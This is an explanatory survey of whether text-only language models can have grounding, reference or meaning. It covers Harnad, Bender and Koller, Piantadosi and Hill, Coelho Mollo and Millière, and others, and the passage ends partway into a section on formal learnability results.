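# Grounding in language models: testing whether training on text alone supports reasoning about things never experienced

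## What grounding is and why text-only training raises the question

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing. In text-only pretraining, that collection includes no pictures, sound, or data from acting on the world and observing the results. A model trained this way has processed the word "coconut" in thousands of sentences but has never seen or touched a coconut.

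Grounding, in the broadest sense, is a connection between a symbol, or a state inside a system, and something outside language. People who have handled coconuts have such a connection for the word "coconut". Philosophers were arguing about whether a machine that only manipulates symbols could have one long before language models existed. More recently, researchers have run experiments, but most of these test how much of the world's layout a model can learn from descriptions and whether it can reason about that layout, which is a slightly different question. Much confusion comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to the other.

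### How a model learns from text

Before a model can process a sentence, software cuts it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook, give the example of a sentence about Leiden, in which the common words stay whole and the city's name splits into "Lei" and "den". The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that one can picture as a position in a space with very many dimensions. From the vectors of the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

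P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₖ are the tokens, and the upright bar means "given".

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in its network. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, training compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, then changes the weights to make that token more probable in that context and the others less probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 50% gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives a penalty of 4.6. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token.

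The distributional hypothesis, the idea that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, is the reason to expect training on text to capture something of meaning. The linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". "Coffee" and "tea" both appear near "drink", "sip" and "brew", so a machine that tracks contexts can infer that they are related without being told what a drink is. In another of the textbook's examples, "cherry" appears near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice, and "strawberry" has a similar set of counts. Treated as vectors, the two sets of counts point in nearly the same direction, and the cosine of the angle between them measures their similarity. Newer models compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, so "bank" has different vectors in a sentence about withdrawing money and a sentence about a river.

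Closeness of this kind is a coarse measure. "North" and "south" have opposite meanings but appear in nearly the same contexts, since most sentences that can contain one can contain the other. To predict well, a model has to distinguish words more finely than that. The experiments largely test how fine these distinctions get.

After training, a user steers the model with a prompt, a text, such as a question or a task, that the model continues. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, describe the standard format, in which the prompt lists several questions with their answers and ends with a new question. A capable model answers it by following the pattern of the examples. This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights. A fact in the model's answer can therefore come from the weights, if the model learned it in training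 (parametric knowledge), or from the prompt. Tests that do not separate these two sources are hard to interpret.

### The symbol grounding problem

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room, using rules written in English to match Chinese characters by shape so well that his written answers passed for a native speaker's. He argued that he would still understand no Chinese, and that neither would a computer following the same rules.

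Ten years later, the psychologist Stevan Harnad turned this into a question about symbol systems, in which explicit rules combine tokens purely by their shape. People can interpret the results as being about something, but they supply the meaning themselves, as readers do with the words in a book. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how a system's symbols could have meaning of their own, rather than meaning that is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

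Harnad's illustration is someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. The learner looks up one string of unknown characters, finds another, and looks that up in turn, on what Harnad called a merry-go-round. He thought this task was difficult but possible, because cryptologists decipher ancient scripts by drawing on a first language and on experience of the world that they share with the writers. In the harder version, the learner has no first language and must acquire Chinese from the dictionary alone. Harnad thought this was impossible, and a purely symbolic machine is in the same situation. He added in a 1990 footnote that access to the entire body of Chinese-language literature would not help, a scenario that resembles text-only pretraining.

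Under this argument, a definition can still ground a new word if the words in it are already grounded. In Harnad's example, someone who can already pick out horses and stripes by sight could read that a zebra is a horse with stripes and then recognise the first zebra they see. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) generalises the point. If a reader has grounded enough of the defining words in some other way, the regress stops, and we can ask how small that starting vocabulary could be. Harnad proposed grounding the starting vocabulary in the senses. A system would need internal analogues of what things look like, together with detectors for the features that separate horses from mules, and the elementary words would be names attached to those detectors. A text-only model appears to start without any words grounded in this way.

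Harnad directed this argument at programs with hand-written rules, and he hoped that neural networks would connect symbols to the things they refer to. But the networks he had in mind took in sensory input, whereas a language model takes in tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the problem therefore still applies. A model's vectors are less arbitrary than dictionary symbols because the statistics of usage shape them, but they are still numbers that represent relations among words. A much-discussed thought experiment about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable raises the same worry about language models in particular.

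Such systems perform better now than they did in 1990. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admits that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him and, he thinks, everyone else. He still holds that it lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, and he tries to explain its success by regularities of language that appear at very large scale. His position is coherent, and it makes the experimental work more interesting because those regularities would have to account for much of what ChatGPT can do.

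Coelho Mollo and Millière found five uses of "grounding" in the literature, which writers often confuse. Referential grounding is whatever makes a representation about a particular thing or property in the world, as "Paris" is about Paris. Sensorimotor grounding links a word to perception or bodily action, as "football" may link to the feel of kicking. The other three uses cover the relations of words to other words, the effort of two speakers to reach a shared understanding, and the link between an expression and a store of recorded facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the symbol grounding problem concerns reference, and that sensorimotor grounding does not solve it by itself, because linking a word to an inner image does not explain what links the image to the world. Engineers also often call an answer "grounded" when it rests on information supplied in the prompt. A model can have this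 contextual grounding whether or not its words refer to anything.

### Structured knowledge

Some knowledge consists of separate facts, and some of it is structured, meaning that the relations among the facts matter. A map is structured knowledge, and so are a family tree and the arrangement of colours by similarity. A common way to write such knowledge down is a knowledge base, a store of facts in the form of triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Take a family of four, Edith, Mara, Jon and Paul:

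- (Edith, parent of, Mara)
- (Mara, parent of, Paul)
- (Jon, parent of, Paul)
- (Mara, married to, Jon)

We can turn the list into a graph by drawing a dot for each person and an arrow for each triple. No triple states who Paul's grandmother is, so we have to follow one arrow back from Paul to Mara and another from Mara to Edith. A question that requires combining two or more facts in this way is called a multi-hop question. Finding Jon's mother-in-law also takes two steps, but it also requires recognizing that marriage holds in both directions.

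Every inference would still hold if we consistently replaced all four names with nonsense strings. The triples also fit any family with the same structure, including an invented one. Adding more triples of the same kind would narrow down the family structure but never identify a particular Edith.

Recovering single triples is also fairly weak evidence of structure. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) accept that language models encode relations such as (Paris, Capital, France), but point out that simple heuristics can often recover them. "Paris" and "France" appear together so often in text that a model could link them by association alone. A match across a whole domain is harder to explain this way, because hundreds of items must each lie at the right distance from all the others. Abdou and colleagues chose colour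 terms for that reason.

### Three questions that come apart

Grounding involves three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others. The reference question is whether a model's words are about anything in the world. The structure question is whether the model has recovered how things in the world relate to one another. The reasoning question is whether it can use those relations to reach conclusions that nobody gave it.

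Directions are the clearest example. Patel and Pavlick note that a model might learn from text that north and south are opposites, while nothing in its training shows it which way to walk when told to go north. They ask the reader to imagine being lost in the woods with a companion who points north, which immediately tells you where south is. If the companion is mistaken and has pointed east, you will infer just as readily that south lies to the west. You understand perfectly how the directions relate in both cases, but in the second case every direction you name is wrong. So knowing how the words relate to each other isn't enough to determine which directions they refer to. Someone pointing correctly just once would settle that, whereas further reasoning about opposites would not.

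Research on maps provides a real instance of this. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, report that earlier studies had reconstructed the relative positions of cities from word statistics but could not distinguish the true layout from one with north and south swapped. Gatti and colleagues used language to orient the map. For 25 European capitals, they took the similarity between a city's vector and the vector for "North" and subtracted its similarity to the vector for "South". Across eight languages, this "linguistic latitude" rose with real latitude, which accounted for about 24% of its variation; the figure for longitude was 10%. The map's orientation was thus partly recovered from text, but only relative to the word "North", so someone who had the whole map but had never seen a compass or the sun would still not know which way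 to turn it.

A system can just as easily reason without its symbols referring to anything. A few lines of conventional code can find Paul's grandmother from the four triples, and nobody supposes that the code refers to Edith. Harnad allowed for this in 1990. He considered grounding a problem for theories of the mind, and saw no reason to demand intrinsic meaning from a machine whose symbols already did what its builders wanted. He did suspect that ungrounded systems would eventually perform worse. This can be tested, and later evidence bears on it. A system can also store structure without reasoning over it, for example by holding both parent triples and never combining them.

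### Why the best models cannot settle it

The leading models of 2026 are not text-only, so we can't find out what training on text alone supports just by examining them. The meaning of "LLM" has also shifted. Van Duijn and colleagues use it in some places for systems that process only language and in others for large networks that also take in images, computer code and tool commands. In 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière already listed GPT-4 among the models trained on images. In a later blog post about their paper, they say that models have since become more multimodal and are more often part of systems that use tools.

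Developers also train these models by reinforcement. The model produces an answer or takes an action, something outside it returns a score, and the training procedure shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. This adds information that was never in the text. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent, a model that can act through software, which deletes a file and then cannot open it. The failure is feedback from the world on the agent's use of "file" and "delete". They add that most such feedback arrives as text in the prompt and affects the weights only if developers later train on the record of what happened. Some philosophers consider feedback decisive. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning on human ratings can give a model the relation to the world that reference requires, and that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. If they are right, a text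 model that has had this extra training is a poor guide to what next-token prediction achieves alone.

Current systems have now produced proofs of open mathematical problems. Such a proof shows that the whole system can reason over highly abstract structure, but not how much of that ability came from predicting text and how much from images, rewards or tools.

The evidence has to come from models trained only on text, or from controlled comparisons between models that are alike except that one also receives, say, pictures. Patel and Pavlick tested text-only models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families, with 124 million to 175 billion weights. These models are old and weak by present standards, so a failure may be due to a model's size, but a success still shows that text was enough.

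A text-only model may still have read perceptual facts in a form it can copy, because people who can see wrote most of its training text. Patel and Pavlick point out that many web tables pair colour names with numerical colour codes, and that discussions of matrices use "left" near the grids of numbers they describe. A model could pass a test on colours or directions by recalling such a page, so a high score means little until the experimenter has ruled that out.

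## Deciding which claim is being tested: the arguments over form and meaning

A text-only model might pass a test on colours or directions even after an experimenter has ruled out recall. Whether this is evidence that the model has acquired meaning depends on what meaning is, and people who agree on every fact about the model disagree about that. The current dispute began in 2020 with an argument by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Most later positions involve rejecting a particular step of it.

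### The argument from form

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) separate form from meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as ink on a page, bytes in a file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, an intent being what a speaker wants to get across or get done. They write the relation as a set of pairs:

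M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains each pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Understanding means getting from e to i. If a guest says "it's cold in here" because they want the window closed, a host who parses the sentence but doesn't realise what the guest wants has not understood them in this sense. Bender and Koller also recognise conventional meaning, the part of meaning that an expression keeps from one use to the next. They hold that this too needs an interpretation, a way to check whether sentences are true against a model of the world.

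Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents.
2. Communicative intents concern things outside language.
3. The text that a language model trains on contains only expressions.
4. Nobody can learn a relation between two sets from examples of one of them.
5. So a model trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

The conclusion is about what any learner could learn from text alone, so it applies regardless of the network's size or how long it trains. It does not cover models that also train on pictures or on the results of their actions. Bender and Koller also predict that a model trained only on form will eventually fail a task that requires connecting words to things. This prediction is the easiest part of their argument to test, and it has held up worse than the rest.

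### The octopus and the Java learner

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk through an underwater telegraph cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. After a while it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

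Bender and Koller think the octopus could manage small talk, because A would read meaning into its replies. In their scenario, a bear then attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for advice. They say the octopus would fail here, because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks.

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, adds two more islanders, C and D, who have become world-class at fending off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. If the octopus listens to them long enough, it can give A excellent advice without ever encountering a stick, because it now has the text on the right subject that it lacked before. Gubelmann also cites Sahlgren and Carlsson's point that very few people could advise someone under attack by a bear, yet nobody concludes that the rest of us don't understand English.

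Coelho Mollo and Millière drop the prediction that the octopus will be found out, because language models already give plausible answers to the sort of question that Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail, such as how to build a coconut catapult. They suppose that the castaways may never notice the switch, and find that the octopus's signals still seem to mean nothing except to the people reading them. This makes the thought experiment harder to refute but less useful to an experimenter, since no answer the octopus gives could count against it.

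In their second example, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code ever published, without a compiler or sample inputs and outputs for any program, and then asking it to execute a program. They think this request would be unreasonable, because the meaning of a program is what a computer does when running it, and the training data didn't include that.

Java gives the argument an exact right answer, but it also exposes a weakness in the third premise. Programmers write code to work, so if Java's plus sign had meant subtraction, they would have put it in different places, and a variable called "total" would appear beside different formulas. Published code therefore contains evidence of what its symbols do, even when every output has been deleted. Some of it also includes tests that assert what a function should return, and there are formal proofs about what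 a learner can get from such assertions.

Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about ordinary language. People tend to narrate events in the order they happened, as in "veni, vidi, vici", and to put words for related things close together. The arrangement of words therefore partly reflects the arrangement of the world, and the training text contains some information about the world outside language. But it contains this information only indirectly, which leaves open whether a learner could ever recover enough of it to learn meaning.

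### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models*, argue that meaning comes from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts, and does not require reference to anything outside language. On this view, someone has the concept of a bachelor if they draw the right inferences between "bachelor", "unmarried" and "man", even if they cannot recognize a bachelor when they see one.

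Ordinary examples support the theory. "Unicorn" means something although it refers to nothing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but astronomers had to discover this, so their meanings must differ. If meaning can exist without reference, and can vary while reference stays the same, a learner who never encounters the referents may still learn much of the meaning. Piantadosi and Hill think the performance of language models is evidence that the models have learned conceptual roles.

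They also conclude that if meaning consists in relations among internal states, one has to examine how those states relate to each other to find out whether a model has it. Nobody can rule it out by pointing to the model's architecture, its training data or the fact that it only predicts tokens. On this view, Bender and Koller's argument can't rule out meaning, because it is entirely about training data.

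Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the theory for a small class of words. The meaning of "and" is arguably just the inferences it allows, so a model that has learned those inferences may represent "and" as meaningfully as anything can. Names and nouns, unlike "and", stand for things, and the relations among words don't determine which things, just as the relations in the family tree of Edith, Mara, Jon and Paul fit any family of the same shape. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this without changing their position, since they never claimed that the theory accounts for reference. A supporter of Bender and Koller could then agree with Piantadosi and Hill about everything a model does and everything inside it, and still refuse to call the result meaning.

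Conceptual role is still the most useful of these positions for experimenters, because it turns the question of meaning into the structure question, which they can answer with measurements.

### Words with a history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) address reference itself, relying on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, for example, said he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could tell them apart. Similarly, a person can refer to a long-dead mathematician while knowing almost nothing true about them, because a chain of speakers has passed down the name.

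This removes Bender and Koller's third premise. A corpus consists of words people used to talk about things, or, as *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes the view, of strings with "natural histories of referential use". If ants happened to trace the word "Paris" in the sand, the shape would refer to nothing because it has no such history, whereas a model's "Paris" descends from millions of human uses. The fourth premise is weakened too, because on this account the learner does not have to work out what the words refer to, any more than Putnam had to work out what an elm looks like.

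It remains doubtful whether a model can be a link in the chain. In Saul Kripke's classic version, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they got it from. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* builds on this kind of requirement. One expression can express different concepts on different occasions, so something about the speaker has to determine which concept is expressed, and the paper argues that language models lack the intentions and other attitudes needed to determine it. Mandelkern and Linzen's reply therefore works only if models have something like an intention to conform to common usage, or if the chain doesn't require one.

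The reply may also establish little. A crude program that picks each word by looking only at the previous one would inherit its vocabulary from the same community. If history alone is enough for reference, the program's "Paris" seems to refer to Paris too. Such reference comes with the words, so it is not evidence about what the model has learned or whether it can reason.

### Does the problem arise at all?

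Gubelmann thinks that Bender and Koller, and most of those who answer them, mistakenly accept what he calls a correspondence theory, in which a word gets its meaning by mapping onto a non-linguistic thing. He prefers the pragmatist view of Ludwig Wittgenstein and Robert Brandom, in which language is a social practice governed by norms and its basic unit is an act a speaker performs with a whole sentence. On this view, "This is a dog" has meaning because a community has norms for when someone may claim it, while "Tkr br drkg" has none because no community uses it. Gubelmann argues that once we have described the practice, we don't also need to explain how the words attach to dogs.

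A model can infer the norms from the patterns they leave in text. Gubelmann concludes that there is no principled limit to how well a model could do at linguistic tasks, and he counts models' performance since ChatGPT's release as evidence for pragmatism and against Bender and Koller. That performance does count against Bender and Koller's prediction, but it is weaker evidence for pragmatism, because the conceptual-role view leads us to expect much the same results.

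Gubelmann makes a separate argument about a model's internal states. Harnad's original target was the computational theory of mind, especially Jerry Fodor's hypothesis that people think in an unconscious inner language, often called Mentalese. Nobody speaks Mentalese, so social norms can't give its symbols meaning, and it makes sense to ask what does. A neural network has no such symbols unless we find a reason to posit them. Fodor's reasons were that human thought is productive (we can form endlessly many new thoughts) and systematic (people who can think some thoughts can also think related ones). In 2024 Gubelmann saw no solid evidence that language models were either, and he described them as not particularly good at valid deduction. He acknowledged that decisive reasons to posit an inner language would reopen the question.

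He can no longer cite weakness in deduction to deny systematic thought to models that prove open mathematical problems, because those models are good at valid deduction. They may still lack a Mentalese, since a network might be systematic in some other way. But Coelho Mollo and Millière's worry does not depend on Mentalese. Neuroscientists say that certain cells in the visual cortex represent edges, without treating those cells as words in an inner language. We can still ask what gives such a state its content, and we can ask the same about a vector.

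Gubelmann also does not think that dissolving the problem gives models understanding. Gubelmann (2024) states in slides for a talk that, on Brandom's view, a language model does not understand meaning, however well it performs.

### Harnad's answer: other people's grounding

In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad distinguishes direct from indirect grounding. Direct grounding is the ability to learn a category through the senses and the body, by trial, error and correction, until one can detect the features that separate members from non-members and "do the right thing with the right kind of thing". Indirect grounding is learning a category from a definition whose words are already grounded, as in his zebra example.

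People who learn this way rely on other words they have already grounded in their own experience. A language model has no such words, so Harnad holds that it cannot do indirect grounding either. He calls what it does "cheating", because it uses statistical patterns in a vast body of text, written by people whose words were grounded, to recombine their language into answers that seem to come from experience. He accepts Bender and Koller's conclusion but not their prediction that the model will fail.

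This is a reasonable explanation of how an ungrounded system could perform so well, but it is difficult to test in writing. Suppose we define an invented animal for a model, describe ten creatures and ask which fit the definition, and it gets all ten right. Harnad can still credit that success to the people who wrote the training text. Attaching a camera would give a better test, because we could see whether the definition alone lets the system recognize the first such animal it meets. But somebody would have to train the link between the camera and the words, and the system would then no longer be text-only.

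### Five senses of grounding

Some of the disagreement so far comes from the word "grounding" itself. Of the five senses that Coelho Mollo and Millière separate, referential grounding connects a representation of "dog" to dogs, and sensorimotor grounding connects it to something like an inner image of a dog. The other three are:

- Relational grounding, which connects the representation to other words, such as "pet" and "furry". Conceptual role belongs here, and so do the word statistics from which models learn.
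- Communicative grounding, the work that two speakers do to make sure they are using "dog" for the same thing, for instance by asking for clarification.
- Epistemic grounding, which connects the word to a store of information about dogs. Their example is MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s that consulted a base of rules and facts to diagnose blood infections.

They then ask which of the five kinds of grounding could stop Harnad's merry-go-round, in which symbols are defined only by other symbols, and eliminate all but referential grounding. Connecting a word to other words does not connect it to the world, apart from special cases such as "and", and neither does connecting it to an inner image. Speakers can only negotiate a shared meaning if their thoughts already have content, and the entries in a knowledge base need interpretation as much as the words that point to them.

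The elimination is convincing, but only for Harnad's question of whether symbols can have meaning of their own. An engineer who only wants contextual grounding can ignore reference. Because these are different senses of grounding, a claim that a model "is grounded" can't be tested until someone says which sense they mean.

### Two conditions for reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a text-only model can have referential grounding. The February 2026 version of their paper takes its account of content from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state represents by its function. The paper sets two conditions.

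The first is a causal-informational relation. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke, and cells in the visual cortex carry information about edges because edges in view activate them. The causal chain can be long and indirect, but the system has to use the information. Every effect carries information about its cause, so without this requirement nearly everything would represent something.

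The second condition is a history of selection that gave the state the function of carrying that information. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood. Likewise, the edge cells exist because they helped animals deal with edges. Having a function makes error possible. When an optical illusion sets off an edge cell with no edge present, the cell has failed to perform its function. Smoke without fire is not an error in this sense, because smoke doesn't have the function of indicating fire.

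Language models meet the first condition through the people who wrote the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with how most of us can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because we learned of it from others. A model is one more link in the same chain. They concede that a model depends on such links completely, whereas a person depends on them only in part.

The second condition is harder to meet because training rewards correct predictions of tokens, which are linguistic. Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting tokens the model's proximate function and ask whether the model's states can also acquire an ultimate function that involves the world. They propose two ways this could happen.

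The first relies on post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. In their example, judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more probable. Internal states that help produce true answers survive this process because they carry information about how things are, so tracking the facts becomes their function. They can have this function even in a model that often makes things up.

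Grindrod (2024) objects that it would be odd if such a marginal procedure gave content to models that had none, since the raw models are already impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is different from having content, since simple animals have states with content and a complicated machine might have none.

Their second route relies on pre-training alone, and they present it more tentatively. Descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe, so a model can predict more text with fewer resources by inferring the situation than by memorising the descriptions. Training therefore favours internal states that track the situation. They think this is most plausible in closed domains with strict rules, which are much tidier than ordinary text. Their main example is a network that learned from transcripts of the board game Othello and came to encode the position on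 the board.

In the 2023 preprint, as Gubelmann describes it, the second and more speculative route was an argument from in-context learning, for example when a prompt asks a model to match colour words to numerical colour codes. In the later version, the second route is an argument from pre-training, and in-context learning only supports it. The change matters because only the second route could show what text prediction achieves by itself, and the later version claims it only for limited domains.

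Two thought experiments show how much the account depends on a model's history. In the first, a network ends up by chance with exactly the weights of a trained model. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that its states represent nothing, because no selection gave them a function. In the second, a model that has only been pre-trained happens to have the same weights as one that has also been post-trained. The two models would give identical answers to every prompt and have identical internal activity, yet the states that post-training grounded in one would be ungrounded in the other. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, examining a finished model cannot by itself establish reference, and the evidence has to include how the model got its weights.

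The conditions may also seem too easy to meet. Commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post about their paper, Wojciech Kryszak pointed out that engineers tune any PID controller, a simple feedback device that can hold a temperature steady, until its internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept much of this, because they claim only that a model's states have content, and explicitly do not claim that the model understands or has a mind. They also warn that the content might not match human concepts, so a state we label "city" may track something for which we have no word.

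### Facts, or what the raters believe?

The selection condition faces a more damaging objection. Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (2023 is the journal issue's date; the paper replies to the 2025 revision), contrasts a language model with a frog. A frog whose fly detector responds to shadows goes hungry, and over many generations only frogs with good detectors remain, so their environment selects them directly. When a model produces a false statement in post-training, nothing happens unless a human rater notices. Cojocariu concludes that the model's selection history depends on the raters for its connection to the world.

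*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, uses teleosemantics to reach a related conclusion. On its account, the states of a pre-trained model represent which words occur together, and fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs.

We can test the post-training argument against this with a made-up case. Suppose every rater believes the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. They prefer answers that say so, and training strengthens whatever states produce those answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière would want to say that these states misrepresent the facts, but the states did exactly what training selected them to do. Their function here seems to be tracking what raters believe, and it is hard to see why it would be different in the many cases where the raters are right.

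Children also learn words from adults who correct them according to what the adults believe, and children's words refer, so the objection may prove too much. Cojocariu answers that a child has met cats before learning the word "cat", so the correction attaches a label to a connection that already exists. That seems right for cats but less so for uranium, which people usually haven't encountered when they learn the word.

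The other reply is that some post-training does not rely on a rater's opinion. When a program has to run, or a formal proof has to pass a checker, the score does not depend on what anybody believes about the answer. The frog comparison works much better in these cases. So the objection seriously weakens the argument from human ratings, but reference remains possible in domains with automatic checks. Even where the objection succeeds, it does not show that the model is confined to language, since people's beliefs are part of the world too.

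The claim about pre-training is harder to resolve. A state that tracks an Othello position also summarises statistics about which moves follow which, and training would keep it whichever of these roles made it useful. When an experimenter changes the state, the predicted moves change to fit the altered board, which shows that the model uses the state. Whether its function is to track the board or the statistics depends on how finely one distinguishes between functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this kind of worry misguided, and would choose whichever description best explains what the system does.

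Cojocariu goes further, holding that no test conducted in language can distinguish genuine grounding from sufficiently powerful mastery of language. On his view, organisms achieve grounding through encounters with the world before they have any words. Anyone who accepts this has no reason to use language tests to look for grounding, though the tests may still reveal structure and reasoning.

### Auditing a claim

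Experimenters cannot wait for philosophers to agree on what meaning is. *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026), a preprint from December 2025 revised in October 2026, proposes a way to examine a grounding claim without first choosing a theory of meaning.

The auditor begins by declaring a standard. This includes the type of meaning at issue, which can be extensional (things and their relations), inferential (what follows from what) or social (commitments and norms). It also includes the items to test, the disturbances to apply and the errors to tolerate. The system encodes a symbol σ as an internal state, and a readout turns that state into a meaning, g(σ). The auditor supplies the intended meaning, I(σ), and a measure of distance d. The error on each item is then

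ε(σ) = d(g(σ), I(σ))

Quigley and Maynard use this error in some of their clauses and bring in other evidence for the rest:

- Authenticity (G0): do the mechanisms belong to the system, and did it acquire them through its own learning or evolution?
- Preservation (G1): does each basic symbol mean what the standard says it should?
- Faithfulness (G2): do combinations of symbols mean what they should (G2a), and does the mechanism responsible contribute to success now, and did it persist because of that contribution (G2b)?
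- Robustness (G3): how far does the meaning shift when the auditor disturbs the input or the internal state?
- Compositionality (G4): does the system build the meaning of a combination from its own meanings for the parts, including combinations that training withheld?

Quigley and Maynard's worked example is an agent that follows commands in a small grid world. It interprets all six basic symbols accurately, with a largest error of 0.098, on "WEST", but fails a withheld command made of familiar words. Quigley and Maynard combined the agent's own interpretations of those words by the declared rule and found that the result would have succeeded. The failure therefore came from how the agent combined the words, which a single overall score would not have shown.

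Declaring a type of meaning, as the framework requires, separates claims that critics often run together. Piantadosi and Hill's claim is inferential, Bender and Koller's is mostly extensional, and Gubelmann's is social, so a model could pass the audit for one type and fail the others. The framework's authenticity clause also guards against the common mistake of assuming that a model uses any information a researcher can extract from it. For example, a researcher might train a probe, a small separate model, to read a city's latitude from a language model's internal activity. Because the probe is not part of the language model, showing that the language model itself uses latitude requires evidence from its own mechanisms.

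The criteria help less where the philosophical disagreement is deepest. The second half of G2b, whether a mechanism persisted because it contributed to success, is a version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's selection condition. In both the grid world and a pilot study of pretrained word vectors, Quigley and Maynard found evidence that the mechanism contributes to success now, but they could not establish why training had kept it. Doing so would probably require controlled training runs in which the experimenter removes the benefit and checks whether the mechanism still develops. The framework also does not answer Cojocariu's argument, because it counts learning from rewards as a system's own learning no matter who provides them.

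Quigley and Maynard also acknowledge that a system that matches the auditor's standard may merely conform to meanings an analyst assigned to it. This leaves open whether those meanings are the system's own. An audit can show which claim a result supports, but a separate argument is needed to establish that the claim amounts to grounding.

### What experiments can reach

| Position | What an experiment could show for it | What an experiment could show against it | What no experiment could settle |
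|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller: form alone cannot yield meaning | Text-only models keep failing tasks that depend on things, whatever text they train on | Success on such tasks with recall ruled out, which defeats the prediction but not the definition of meaning | Whether meaning is a relation to communicative intents |
| Piantadosi and Hill: meaning is conceptual role | Relations among a model's states match human ones across a whole domain and drive its inferences | The match disappears once word association can no longer produce it | Whether conceptual role without reference deserves the name "meaning" |
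| Mandelkern and Linzen: words refer through their history | Very little, since we already know that people wrote the text | A model uses a familiar word in a way that has come loose from the community's use | Whether a speaker without intentions can carry on the chain |
| Gubelmann: the problem does not arise | Models follow norms of use in situations that their text did not cover | A linguistic task that no amount of text improves, or strong evidence of an inner language | Whether norms of use are all there is to meaning |
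| Harnad: models recombine other people's grounded language | A text-trained model with a new camera gets no help from definitions in recognising things | A definition alone lets it pick out a kind of thing it has never seen | Whether recombining grounded language could itself amount to meaning |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière: selected states refer | States track facts, affect answers and develop in training because they improve results | States follow raters' beliefs or word statistics where these part from the facts | Whether a history of selection is what gives a state its content |
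| Cojocariu: grounding requires an organism's encounters with the world | Nothing, if the test takes place in language | Nothing, if the test takes place in language | Whether grounding is an achievement of organisms or a property of representations |

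## Working out what text can reveal in principle

Bender and Koller's Java argument has a loophole, because published code includes tests that specify what a program should return. Whether a learner with unlimited text and time could learn meaning from those tests is a mathematical question, and several groups have proved theorems about it. The theorems define "meaning" narrowly, mostly as which expressions have the same value and which sentences follow from which, so they are relevant to the structure question but hardly to reference.

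### Assertions and emulation

In programming, an assertion is a line stating that two expressions have the same value, for instance that a doubling function returns 6 for the input 3. Programmers expect their assertions to hold, so code with many assertions contains many true equations. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a learner could learn from such equations. They replaced the text with an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers any question about whether two expressions are equal in a given context. A corpus contains only the equations that somebody wrote, so a learner that fails with the oracle would also fail with assertions in text.

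The context of an expression is the text to its left and right. If ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of expression e in context κ, the oracle is

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

Their standard of success is emulation, which uses two programs. The first turns each expression into a representation, using a finite number of queries to the oracle. The second receives two representations and a context, and must determine whether the expressions are equal in that context. It can't query the oracle, so any information it uses from the oracle must be in the representations. The same two programs must work for every language in a given class, because the language to be learned isn't known in advance.

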